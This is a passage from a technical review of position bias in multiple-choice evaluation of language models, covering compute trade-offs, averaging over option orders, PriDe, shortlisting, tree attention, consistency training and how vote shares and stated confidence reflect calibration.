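Someone who runs a model on their own computer can spend a fixed budget on more precise weights or on more orders. Khan and colleagues priced both by the amount of weight data the computer reads, counting one run with 16-bit weights as 1. Running $K$ orders with $b$-bit weights costs

$$\frac{K\,(b + 0.25)}{16}$$

where the extra quarter of a bit covers a scaling factor shared by each group of 64 weights. A 6-bit run costs 0.39 and a 4-bit run 0.27.

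Rounding to 6 bits lost no accuracy, so the resources it saved could be used to run another order. Two 6-bit runs used 0.78 times the resources of a single 16-bit run and beat it by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger. Rounding to 4 bits reduced accuracy too much for extra orders to recover it efficiently. Two 4-bit runs used about the same resources as one 8-bit run but were 8.3 and 2.1 points less accurate. Four 4-bit runs used slightly more than a 16-bit run and only matched its accuracy. At 3 bits, both models were close to guessing, and running four orders left them at 26% and 28%.

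The resulting rule is to use 4-bit weights and one order when the budget is below 0.39, and 6-bit weights with as many orders as the budget allows, up to four, when it is above that. A second order fits within the budget at 0.78, a third at 1.17 and a fourth at 1.56.

The thresholds are less certain than the general advice. They assume that the computer reads every weight at the stated precision, but one large table of weights stayed at 16 bits. Counting that table in full raises the figure for a 6-bit run to between 0.50 and 0.55. Khan and colleagues also used the simplest rounding method, and better ones lose less at 4 bits. If the computer processes all four orders in one batch, it can read the weights once for all of them, so the extra orders add almost no weight reading.

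The rule is also designed for accuracy. For calibration, 6-bit weights did about as well as 16-bit weights after four orders, with an ECE of 0.033 and 0.097. The paper reports no ECE for two or three orders, so a practitioner who cares mainly about calibration has no evidence for running fewer than the full set.

### What happens in larger models

Both models are tiny by current standards and come from the same family. Khan and colleagues prompted them with plain text instead of the usual chat format, which can change calibration. Averaging can help only to the extent that the probabilities differ between orders, and larger models tend to depend less on option order.

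Hanna and Feng tested two commercial and two open models, taking a majority vote over four rotations of the answer options. The table gives accuracy on their 1,140 MMLU questions, first with direct answers and then with the model told to reason before answering.

| Model | Direct, one order | Direct, vote | Reasoning, one order | Reasoning, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
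| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 70.7% |

With direct answers, three of the four models gained less than one point. Even Haiku's small gain may be unrelated to option order. With a single order, 35 of its replies had no readable answer and counted as wrong, while voting across orders left only 13 questions without one. Among the questions with a readable answer, its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.4%. With reasoning, every model except GPT-4.1 mini gained more than it did with direct answers, perhaps because each order also prompts a different line of reasoning and the vote averages out some of the mistakes.

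Hanna and Feng measured accuracy and stability, not calibration, and Zhang measured calibration only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. These results don't show whether averaging over option orders improves calibration in the large models people use most. The gain may be small. When Ok and colleagues reordered the options for GPT-6.1 Sol, its answers changed no more often than when they repeated the same prompt. If its probabilities are as stable as its answers, averaging them across orders would leave any overconfidence in place.

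Model size alone is a poor guide to how much option order affects accuracy, though. Liu and colleagues tested decision models with up to 27 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, the largest lost only about three points less accuracy in its worst orders than a model with 2.2 billion parameters did. Practitioners therefore have to measure the effect on their own model.

### When to stop adding orders

Before running extra option orders, evaluators should check how the answer letter is tokenized, which requires no additional runs. The prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and many models store a space and the following letter as a single token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that treating the space and letter as one token improved results, and that this had a larger effect than the differences between five random option orders.

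After that, the decision to buy a further set of orders can rest on a number that needs no labels. Suppose one balanced set gives option $j$ an averaged probability of $a_j$ and another gives it $b_j$. Combining the two sets improves the Brier score, relative to their average score, by exactly

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_j (a_j - b_j)^2$$

If one set gives the top two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the other gives them 0.50 and 0.40, and the remaining options have the same probabilities in both, the improvement is (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. If the sets are interchangeable, a third set should on average add one-third as much improvement as the second did.

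This leads to a stopping rule, which a practitioner can settle on a few hundred questions before running the rest:

1. Run the questions twice in one order and once in another. If reordering changes no more answers than repetition, and the probabilities are just as stable, use one order.
2. Otherwise run a full balanced set, with one order per option. Stopping partway leaves some of the position preference in place.
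3. Run a second balanced set, such as the rotations of the reversed list, and average the formula above over the questions. If the result is below a tolerance chosen in advance, such as 0.005, stop at one set. If it is higher, keep both and test a third.
4. On labelled questions, compare the result with one order and a fitted temperature. Keep the extra orders only if they improve accuracy or the Brier score by enough to justify their cost.

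Questions where the first order already gives a clear answer can also be given fewer runs. Ok and colleagues found that a small gap between the top two options identified unstable questions well, with a median AUROC of 0.85. In *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026), a small decision model changed its answer on 54% of the questions in its least confident third and on 8% in its most confident third. Running one order for the most confident third and four for the rest would cut the average from four runs to three. The two groups would then need separate temperatures, because a confidence of 0.9 from a single order doesn't mean the same as 0.9 averaged over four.

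Agreement between orders is a bad reason to stop early. If a practitioner stops as soon as two orders agree, every question that stops there will show perfect agreement, even if the next order would have produced a different answer. It is safer to add up each option's probabilities across orders and stop only when the remaining orders cannot change the winner. After three of four orders, the leading option's total must exceed the runner-up's by more than 1. The last order can still change the confidence in that answer. If the answer's probability was 0.95 in each of the first three orders, its final average could be anywhere between 0.71 and 0.96.

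## Cheaper ways to remove the effect of option order

Running every rotation takes ten runs for a ten-option MMLU-Pro question and 151 for a voice assistant that sorts each request into one of 151 intents. On the graphics card that Liu and colleagues used, one run over 151 options took a median of 41 milliseconds, and running all the rotations took 4.8 seconds. Methods that need fewer runs per question estimate the position preference once and correct for it, reorder only the plausible options, change how the model processes the list, or train the model to give the same answer whatever the order of the options.

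### Estimating the preference once

PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, relies on the position-factor model, in which an option's probability is proportional to its content score times a factor for its position. If those factors are the same for every question, a practitioner can measure them on a few questions and correct the rest:

1. Pick about 5% of the questions and run each one in all its rotations. The right answers are not needed.
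2. For each of these questions, average the log-probabilities by letter instead of by option. Every option visits every letter once, so the contents add equally to all letters and only the position factors remain. Rescale them to sum to one.
3. Average the results over the sampled questions to get one factor $\hat b_r$ for each position $r$.
4. Run every other question once, divide the probability at each position by that position's factor, and rescale:

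$$\tilde p_r = \frac{p_r/\hat b_r}{\sum_s p_s/\hat b_s}$$

In the earlier example, the factors were 0.55 for A and 0.15 for each other letter. When option 2 stood at A and option 1 at D, the model gave option 2 a probability of 0.48 and option 1 a probability of 0.33, so it chose option 2. Dividing each probability by its letter's factor gives 0.87 for option 2 and 2.17 for option 1. After rescaling, option 2 has 0.20 and option 1 has 0.50, which are their content scores.

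With a 5% sample, PriDe takes an average of $1 + (K-1)/20$ runs per question. That is 1.15 runs for four options, 1.45 for ten and 8.5 for 151.

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models. When only a few extra runs were allowed, it reduced the preference more than using the same number of runs to rotate the options in some of the questions. The estimated factors barely changed whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the questions. Factors from one subject also worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

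PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, usually to one of its original top two choices. Averaging over rotations also changed confident answers and flattened the probabilities much more. In the small models that Khan and colleagues tested, most of the calibration gain from rotations came from lower confidence, so PriDe will probably bring less of that gain.

### Why one correction per position can fail

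PriDe did badly in a recent test on a decision model, which returns a probability for every listed option without writing text. TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026, according to *Beyond Ranking* (2026), and OpenAI offers a similar service, the Decisions API. Developers use these models to route documents or choose an AI agent's next tool. The lists can be long, and often nobody reviews the choice.

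Most decision models read the options one after another, so order still matters, and more so as the list grows. Liu and colleagues measured the share of questions a model got right in all the orders they tried. For OpenAI's service, this share was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four intents to choose from, but 44.2% with 151.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight different option orders with eight repetitions of the same order. The share of questions on which Jev changed its answer was about 26 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition. For six models that generate text, the difference was only 2 to 7 points.

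Liu and colleagues then compared eight remedies on their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, using seven datasets that covered exam questions, intents, and the next element to click on a web page. The gap is again average accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly in every tested order. The table omits full rotations, which they did not run on the two datasets with the longest lists.

| Method | Runs per question | Average accuracy | Gap |
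|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| PriDe | 1, plus rotations for 5% of questions | 67.9% | 12.5 points |
| A separate temperature for each position | 1 | 68.0% | 10.4 points |
| Training on two differently ordered copies of the data | 1 | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Two random orders | 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 points |
| Four random orders | 4 | 68.5% | 5.0 points |
| Eight random orders | 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 points |
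| Shortlist, then rotations | 1, plus one per shortlisted option | 68.5% | 0 |
| Options encoded without the question | 1, plus a short one per option | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, with training | 1 | 67.9% | 0 |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 1 | 66.8% | 0 |

PriDe widened the gap, partly because of noise. On the three intent datasets, it had to estimate between 60 and 151 factors from a 5% sample of only 10 or 15 questions. On the dataset with 151 intents, the gap grew from 10.7 to 16.9 points. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because on MMLU PriDe estimated only four factors from about 95 questions, and the gap still grew from 9.1 to 9.3 points.

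Liu and colleagues infer that most of the order effects in this model are specific to each question. Suppose a model triples the odds of the first of two options on half of the questions, and of the second option on the other half. PriDe's average factors for the two positions would be equal, so its correction would change nothing, even though order distorts the answer to every question. Rotating the options separately for each question removes the distortion in both halves. Using a separate temperature for each position has the same weakness as PriDe, because it also applies one correction to all questions.

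The result may not carry over to every model. Liu and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over the positions in their training data, which should have kept the model from forming a general preference for one position, so PriDe had little to remove. PriDe is more likely to help a model that answers A on 78% of its runs, like the 4-bit one described earlier.

Even then, PriDe may not make answers consistent. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) tested it on three models with about three billion parameters. PriDe raised accuracy in the original order more than the three other remedies they tested did, but the variance of each option's probability across orders nearly tripled.

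A practitioner can check for this problem before using PriDe, because step 2 gives a separate set of factors for each sampled question. A single correction is reasonable if the model favours the same letters on most of those questions, but it will do little good if the favoured letters vary between questions.

### Shortlisting the options or reusing the question

A long list often contains only a few serious candidates. The method in *Consider, Then Choose*, called Runoff, finds them first and then rotates only those. Liu and colleagues implemented it as follows:

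1. Show the model each option alone and ask whether it is right. The option's score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".
2. Turn the scores into probabilities and keep the top options until they hold 99% of the total, with a minimum of three.
3. List the survivors from highest to lowest score, run every rotation of that list, and average the log-probabilities.

The model scores each option without seeing the others, and these scores determine the order of the shortlist, so the original order does not affect the result.

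How many runs the method saves depends on how clearly the scores separate the options. In Liu and colleagues' model, the scores often didn't separate them clearly, so the method needed an average of 4.8 runs on MMLU and 10.4 on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than full rotations would take. With 151 intents, it needed 98 runs and took a median of 2.8 seconds. A threshold below 99% would shorten the list but drop the right answer more often.

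Running the shortlist only once takes much less compute than running every rotation. In *Consider, Then Choose*, the yes-or-no scores alone gave an average accuracy of 63.3%. Adding a single run with the shortlist in score order raised it to 67.3%, and running all the rotations instead raised it to 69.0%. The flip rate was zero in each case.

A model with a flip rate of zero can still have a position preference. In the single-run version, the option with the highest score always comes first, so a model that favours the first position gives that option the same unfair advantage every time. Sorting the options alphabetically and running the model once would also give the same answer for any original order, without removing any of the preference.

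Another way to save compute is to avoid processing the question again for every order. In most language models, each token depends only on the tokens before it. If the question comes before the options, the model's internal results for the question are the same in every order. Guda and colleagues compute them once, store them, and process only the options again. This gives the same average as ordinary runs. For $k$ orders, with $Q$ tokens before the options and $O$ tokens in the options, the share of tokens saved is

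$$\frac{(k-1)\,Q}{k\,(Q+O)}$$

In their experiments, the saving was between 36% and 55%. The saving is largest when the question includes a long document. With a 10,000-token document and 100 tokens of options, running four orders requires processing 10,400 tokens instead of 40,400, only 3% more than a single run. With a short request and 151 intents, the options make up most of the prompt, so there is little to reuse. The method also requires control over how the model runs, and any instruction placed after the options has to be processed again for each order.

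### Stopping the options from seeing one another

Order can affect an option's score because the model processes the list as one text. Its internal representation of option C draws on A and B through attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from earlier ones. Moving C to the front changes its representation because A and B no longer come before it.

Tree attention gives each option the same representation wherever it appears in the list. Each option's tokens can attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options. The model also numbers each option's tokens as if that option came directly after the question, so all options start at the same position. A final token then attends to the question and all the options, and the model scores each option by comparing the option's representation with the final token's.

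This needs only one run. With 151 intents, it took a median of 44 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the ordinary model. Training took about 20% longer per step. The trained version matched the ordinary model's average accuracy, while adding the mask to a finished model cost 1.1 points. (In practice, rounding in the hardware still changed up to 0.06% of answers between pairs of orders.)

Amit (2026) tested a similar design on three base models with one to four billion parameters in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*. The design consistently reduced order effects while keeping accuracy competitive. Most of the reduction came from separating the options from one another, and the shared numbering removed the remaining order effects.

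Average accuracy fell by 7.4 points when Liu and colleagues also hid the question from the options, encoding each option alone and then comparing it with the question. This design did worst on negated questions, answering 44.4% correctly, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. For example, when asked which of several things is not an electromagnetic wave, it chose X-rays instead of sound, presumably because X-rays match the topic.

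Tree attention requires access to the model's internals, so users of a hosted service cannot add it. Liu and colleagues' prompts do not label the options with letters. If a prompt labels them A to D, each letter becomes part of its option's text, so a preference for the letter A could remain. Tree attention is also poorly suited to an option such as "all of the above", because the model has to encode it without attending to the options it refers to.

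### Training for the same answer in every order

The simplest training remedy is to show the model each question several times, with the options in a new order each time. This helped little in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Four passes over the data reduced the gap from 10.4 to 9.5 points, and accuracy on the datasets unlike the training data fell from 59.5% to 57.1%. Four passes with the order fixed raised the gap to 14.2 points, so the new orders did help, but repeating the questions cancelled most of the benefit.

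PA-GRPO rewards consistency directly. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, started from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. PA-GRPO puts each four-option question in five orders, the four rotations and the reversed list, and treats the answers to all five as one group. Apart from small terms for length and format, an answer's reward is

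$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{agree}}$$

Both terms are either 1 or −1. The second is 1 if the answer matches the group's most common choice, and −1 if it doesn't or if there is a tie.

The measure here is the average share of a question's 24 option orders that give its most common answer. On a short version of MMLU, PA-GRPO raised this share from 68.9% to 81.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 77.9%, so most of the improvement came from training on the task. PA-GRPO's extra terms mattered more for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where ordinary GRPO raised the share from 48.2% to 63.2% and PA-GRPO raised it to 72.4%.

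The agreement term also rewards shared mistakes. With $\lambda = 1$, the value the researchers chose, a wrong answer that matches the majority scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as a right answer that differs from the majority (1 − 1 = 0). With $\lambda = 2$, the wrong answer would score higher. This matters most on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

Guda and colleagues' method trains a small set of added weights to reduce the variance of each option's log-probability across orders, and it doesn't need the correct answers to do so. On average across their models and datasets, the variance of the probabilities fell by 58%, and the share of answers that changed when the options were listed in reverse fell by 52%.

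A model could reach zero variance by giving every option the same probability, so Guda and colleagues added a penalty on entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The penalty raises confidence on every question, whether or not the model's answer is correct, so it tends to make an overconfident model more overconfident. They measured accuracy and consistency but not calibration, so the size of this effect is unknown.

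### A model can be equally overconfident in every order

An order-invariant model gives the same answer, or the same probabilities, whatever the order of the options, but those probabilities may still be miscalibrated. For example, a model that chooses the same answer with probability 0.95 in every order, and is right on 70% of questions, has a flip rate of zero and an ECE of 0.25.

Song and colleagues show that a model can choose the same option in every order and still be wrong. They tested two versions of Jev on 1,700 questions, mostly on graduate-level subjects and the rest from law exams, with each question's options in eight different orders. Jev chose the same option every time on about 58% of the questions, and more than a third of those answers were wrong. On a sample from MMLU-Pro, which was easier for Jev, between 8% and 9% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

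Liu and colleagues report accuracy and flip rates but no measure of calibration, so their study doesn't show whether tree attention makes confidence better or worse. Studies of existing decision models suggest that overconfidence is common:

- In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), Jev's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on every benchmark, by 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points.
- *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports calibration errors of 8.9 points for Perplexity's decision model, 13.8 for Jev and 19.3 for a model called Clef, all from overconfidence.
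- In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), Jev had an ECE of only 0.028 when the researchers pooled 22 datasets, but it was overconfident on 20 of them.
- In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Jev's median ECE over 15 tasks was 0.157.

Jev's answers depend on option order, so some of this overconfidence may come from position effects. The results also vary widely, so a low ECE on one collection is weak evidence of good calibration on a new task.

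Tree attention uses a single run, so it doesn't lower confidence the way averaging over orders does. As with any single prompt, the remedy is to fit a correction on labelled questions. *Beyond Ranking* used a correction with two fitted numbers, which removed much of the error in Jev's estimates of whether a passage was relevant to a search. The correction was fitted on one dataset and also worked on a second.

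An order-invariant model's predictions also don't differ between orders, so running it in more orders has no benefit. The label-free test for adding another set of orders would always return zero, even if the model were badly calibrated.

That disagreement can help identify questions the model is more likely to get wrong. Song and colleagues' figures imply that Jev was right about a third of the time on questions where its answer changed with the order, compared with about 63% where it never changed. An order-invariant model gives the same answer in every order, so changes in its answer can't be used to tell these questions apart.

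The loss is smaller when the model returns probabilities, because a small gap between the top two options already identifies most of the unstable questions. It matters more for a model trained with PA-GRPO that returns only text. The model's answers may still change sometimes with the option order, but agreement across orders is weaker evidence that an answer is right when training rewarded that agreement. Rewording the prompt can still reveal some uncertainty, since none of these methods removes a model's sensitivity to wording.

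### Matching the method to the task

The table assumes that the practitioner will fit a temperature to the final probabilities and test the result on separate labelled questions.

| Number of options | Access to the model | Budget per question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Option probabilities | One run per option | Average over all rotations |
| 2 to 5 | Option probabilities | Little more than one run | PriDe if most sampled questions favour the same letters, otherwise one order |
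| 2 to 5, after a long document | Weights | Little more than one run | All rotations, storing the results for the document |
| 6 to 20 | Option probabilities | Four to eight runs | Average over random orders |
| More than 20 | Option probabilities | Four to eight runs | Average over random orders, or shortlist and run the shortlist once in score order |
| Any number | Weights of a decision model, no training | One run | Tree attention, for about one point of accuracy |
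| Any number | Weights and training data | One run | A decision model trained with tree attention |
| 2 to 5, with written reasoning | Weights and labelled training questions | One run | PA-GRPO, with a check for shared mistakes |

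## Models that return only text or reason before answering

Many commercial services return text without the model's probabilities. Even when a service does return probabilities for the answer letters, they are a poor measure of the model's uncertainty if it reasons first. After writing "so the answer is C", the model gives C a probability close to one because it is repeating a conclusion already in the text. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model happens to write before that conclusion.

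Let $P(r)$ be the probability that the model writes reasoning $r$, and $P(j \mid r)$ the probability that it then chooses option $j$. Its overall probability of choosing $j$ is

$$P(j) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(j \mid r)$$

The final letter of a single run gives only $P(j \mid r)$, where $r$ is the reasoning in that run. If a model reasons its way to C in 70% of runs and to B in 30%, the final letter looks certain every time, but $P(\text{C})$ is 0.70. Over several runs, the winning answer's share of the votes estimates its $P(j)$. The other usable signal is the confidence that the model states in words or as a percentage.

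### First letters and written answers

Letter probabilities can mislead even when the model doesn't reason first. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four small chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They checked whether the most probable letter at the start of the reply matched the option the model wrote. The last column gives the entropy, in bits, of a model's answers to the same question under different option orders. Lower entropy means more stable answers.

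| Model | First letter differs from written answer | Accuracy, first letter → written | Entropy across orders, first letter → written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% → 53.6% | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% → 47.6% | 0.96 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% → 43.1% | 1.04 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% → 50.8% | 0.87 → 0.56 |

Part of the mismatch arises because Llama 2 starts its replies with a space and Gemma usually starts with "Answer:", so the letter comes second or third. Reading the later token helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable. In the two models with mismatches above 50%, the written answers also showed less letter preference than first-letter answers corrected with PriDe. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already found that first letters misrepresent written answers, and warned about sensitive topics in particular, because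 a model may refuse to answer in writing while its letter probabilities still favor one option.

These models are old and small, and a model told to reply with one letter doesn't reason first, so the mismatch rates are weak evidence about current systems. The rate is easy to measure on one's own model, though, with a few hundred questions. If the two answers often differ, it is better to use the written ones.

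### The arithmetic of vote share

With four runs, the vote share can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and 0.25 means that every run gave a different answer. If a model returns its favourite answer with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the share of $n$ runs that return it has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.8$, that is 0.20 with four runs and 0.10 with sixteen. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

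If a model gives its most likely answer with probability $p = 0.8$ on each run, four runs all return that answer 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so a unanimous vote is weak evidence that $p$ is close to 1. Even with $p = 0.6$, all four runs return the most likely answer 13% of the time. With sixteen runs, a model with $p = 0.8$ gives a unanimous vote for that answer only 3% of the time.

The winner's share is also biased upwards, because one picks the winner after counting. Suppose a model is split evenly between two options. Four runs divide 2–2 with probability 6/16, 3–1 with probability 8/16 and 4–0 with probability 2/16, so the winner's average share is

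$$\tfrac{6}{16}(0.5) + \tfrac{8}{16}(0.75) + \tfrac{2}{16}(1) \approx 0.69$$

A model that chooses between two options at random therefore appears 69% confident on average after four runs, and 60% confident after sixteen. The bias is much smaller when the model strongly favours one option. If it chooses one of two options with probability $p = 0.8$, four runs give an average confidence of 0.81.

Temperature scaling can't change a unanimous vote, because zero and one stay the same when raised to any positive power. One remedy is to add one extra vote, divided equally among the options. With four options, a 4–0 vote then gives the winner 4.25/5, or 0.85, and each of the others 0.05. A fitted temperature can adjust these numbers. Because there are so few possible vote shares, a practitioner can instead measure how often unanimous answers, 3–1 answers and so on were right on labelled questions,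 and use those rates as the confidences.

### Telling an order effect from chance

Two runs of a text-only model can give different answers because the option order changed or because the model sampled a different line of reasoning. To separate these causes, an evaluator can run the same order several times and compare the rate of disagreement among those runs with the rate among runs in different orders.

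*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares the effects of repeating a request and reversing the options on Jev, a decision model choosing between two statements. Repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Chance accounts for only about 1.4 of those percentage points, so the order caused most of the changes.

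The size of the order effect has an exact form. Let the model choose option $j$ with probability $p_j$ under one order and $q_j$ under another. Two runs under the first order disagree with probability $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, and two runs under different orders disagree with probability $1 - \sum_j p_j q_j$. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two orders from the disagreement between them leaves

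$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$$

This is zero only if the two orders give the same probabilities. It is also exactly twice the Brier score improvement from averaging the two orders, so the earlier stopping rule works without access to probabilities.

Repeating both orders is important. Suppose a model chooses answer A over answer B 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. Two runs disagree 18% of the time when both use the first order, 48% when both use the second, and 42% when each uses a different order. Someone who repeated only the second order would conclude that reordering causes no extra disagreement. The average disagreement within the two orders is 33%, 9 points below the disagreement between them, and those 9 points are the order effect. Two runs in each of two orders, on a few hundred questions, are enough for a usable estimate.

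A weaker test reorders the options and counts how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on the American law school admission test. Small models changed 25–30% of their answers, about equally in both directions, and the paper concludes that the changes were random. But an order effect that helps on some questions and hurts on others could produce the same result. Khan and Logesh L found an effect of this kind in a version of their Maya decision model, which returns probabilities, so its answers don't depend on sampling. Under 24 random orders, its answer changed on 10.7% of 270 items, although the position of the right answer had no detectable effect on its overall accuracy (p = 0.57).

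If option order does affect a model's answers, users who see only the text output have few remedies. They can't use PriDe, which needs the probabilities of the option letters. *GYROval* (2026) reports that neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. It concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for services that return only text.

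Reordering can use the same number of runs as resampling, since each run can use a new order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared the two at ten runs each, using models that graded texts on a five-point scale. When the five scores were listed in balanced orders, the models' grades agreed better with human graders than when one order was repeated in 8 of 12 comparisons, and were never detectably worse. The improvement occurred with the most biased models.

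### Why accurate models can look unbiased

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models on questions from five MMLU subjects: GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Tamba ran every option order for each question, at temperature zero to limit sampling randomness. In 24,000 calls, position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's base accuracy on a subject was between roughly 60% and 95%.

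The upper limit is a ceiling effect. If a model averages 98% over the four positions of the right answer, its accuracy at the worst position can't be below 92%, even if all its errors fall there. At an average of 80%, it could be as low as 20%. High accuracy also leaves few errors to analyze. If Tamba divided the calls evenly, each model answered 50 questions per subject in all 24 orders, and at 98% accuracy its errors in a subject would equal about one question missed in every order. Tamba therefore interprets the lack of a signal in top models on MMLU as "not measurable, not unbiased".

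On an official law school test of 77 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.7% with the original order and 97.4% with a shuffled one, a difference of one question. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the accuracy of the best models differed by less than two points, which is better evidence that order made little difference to their scores on this exam. Neither result shows what would happen on harder questions. *Where You Put It Matters* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on audio tasks where it averaged only 67.9%, and found a gap of 5.8 points between the best and worst positions.

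The band's limits also depend on the size of the sample and the bias. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) collected 29,580 answers from Claude to five-option scenarios about military escalation. Claude chose A 22.1% of the time, compared with an expected 20%. That difference is about nine standard errors, but with 300 answers it would have been less than one. At the lower end, Tamba found that other effects obscured the signal in hard subjects, but a strong enough preference is still obvious there, as in the 4-bit model that Khan and colleagues tested.

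If a model correctly answers 98% of the questions it will face, a hidden position bias can do little harm to accuracy. But a bias that stays hidden in a test on easy questions can do more harm on hard ones, so the order test should use questions about as hard as the ones the model will get in deployment.

### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. They then let the model write an answer and had a second language model judge whether it matched the correct one. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also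 gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, so it probably means 1.7.)

The result fits the mismatch between first letters and written answers. A template that changes how the model opens its reply can ruin a probability-based score without changing the answer. The judge doesn't always have to be a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results.

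But a stable average doesn't imply stable answers. If one template makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. The paper's own human check shows how common such changes are. Annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. This is how often the verdict was the same every time:

| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
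|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |

Hua, Tang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates barely matter, which is fair for average accuracy but not for confidence in a single answer. On about half of the hardest questions, the model was right with at least one template and wrong with another. The table also understates how often answers changed, because two different wrong answers both count as wrong. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier version of this objection, that the spread of accuracy across templates doesn't show whether a model repeats one wrong answer or gives several.

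Kozodoi and colleagues reply that a change of scoring method can't explain their disagreement rates, because they used one fixed extraction rule to compare a model's answers to different wordings. That is mostly right, although a fixed rule can still fail more often on some wordings than on others. But in their tests, resampling without rewording produced more than four-fifths as much disagreement as paraphrasing, so much of what looks like sensitivity to wording is sampling randomness.

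The judge may be unstable too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses, with 20 trials per question. The two sets led to the same majority verdict on only eight of ten questions for one model and seven of ten for the other. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a key. The judges in *Flaw or Artifact?* had the easier task of checking answers, and they agreed closely with human annotators.

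It's worth reading a sample of the disagreements before treating them as uncertainty. A reply that the script can't parse should count as missing, not as a vote for another answer.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence compared

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that use only text. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, usually letting the model reason before answering. The multiple-choice questions were 500 from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. These are averages over the four models:

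| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer, one run | 0.758 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, one run | 0.795 | 0.089 | 0.156 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.692 | 0.166 | 0.185 |
| Stated confidence in one answer, averaged over five runs | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.154 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged over five runs | 0.844 | 0.060 | 0.129 |

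Agreement alone ranked answers worse than a single stated confidence. Five answers allow only a few patterns of agreement, so many questions receive the same score, and a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in every run. Asking the model for probabilities over several candidates helped more than asking for its confidence in one answer, presumably because the model has to compare the candidates. Averaging these probabilities over five runs gave the lowest ECE and Brier score of any method tested on these questions.

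Two methods designed for multiple choice had slightly higher AUROCs of about 0.86. One has the model argue for every option before it assigns probabilities. The other replaces the text of the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model chooses that option again. Their ECEs were 0.134 and 0.120, so they ranked answers well but were less well calibrated.

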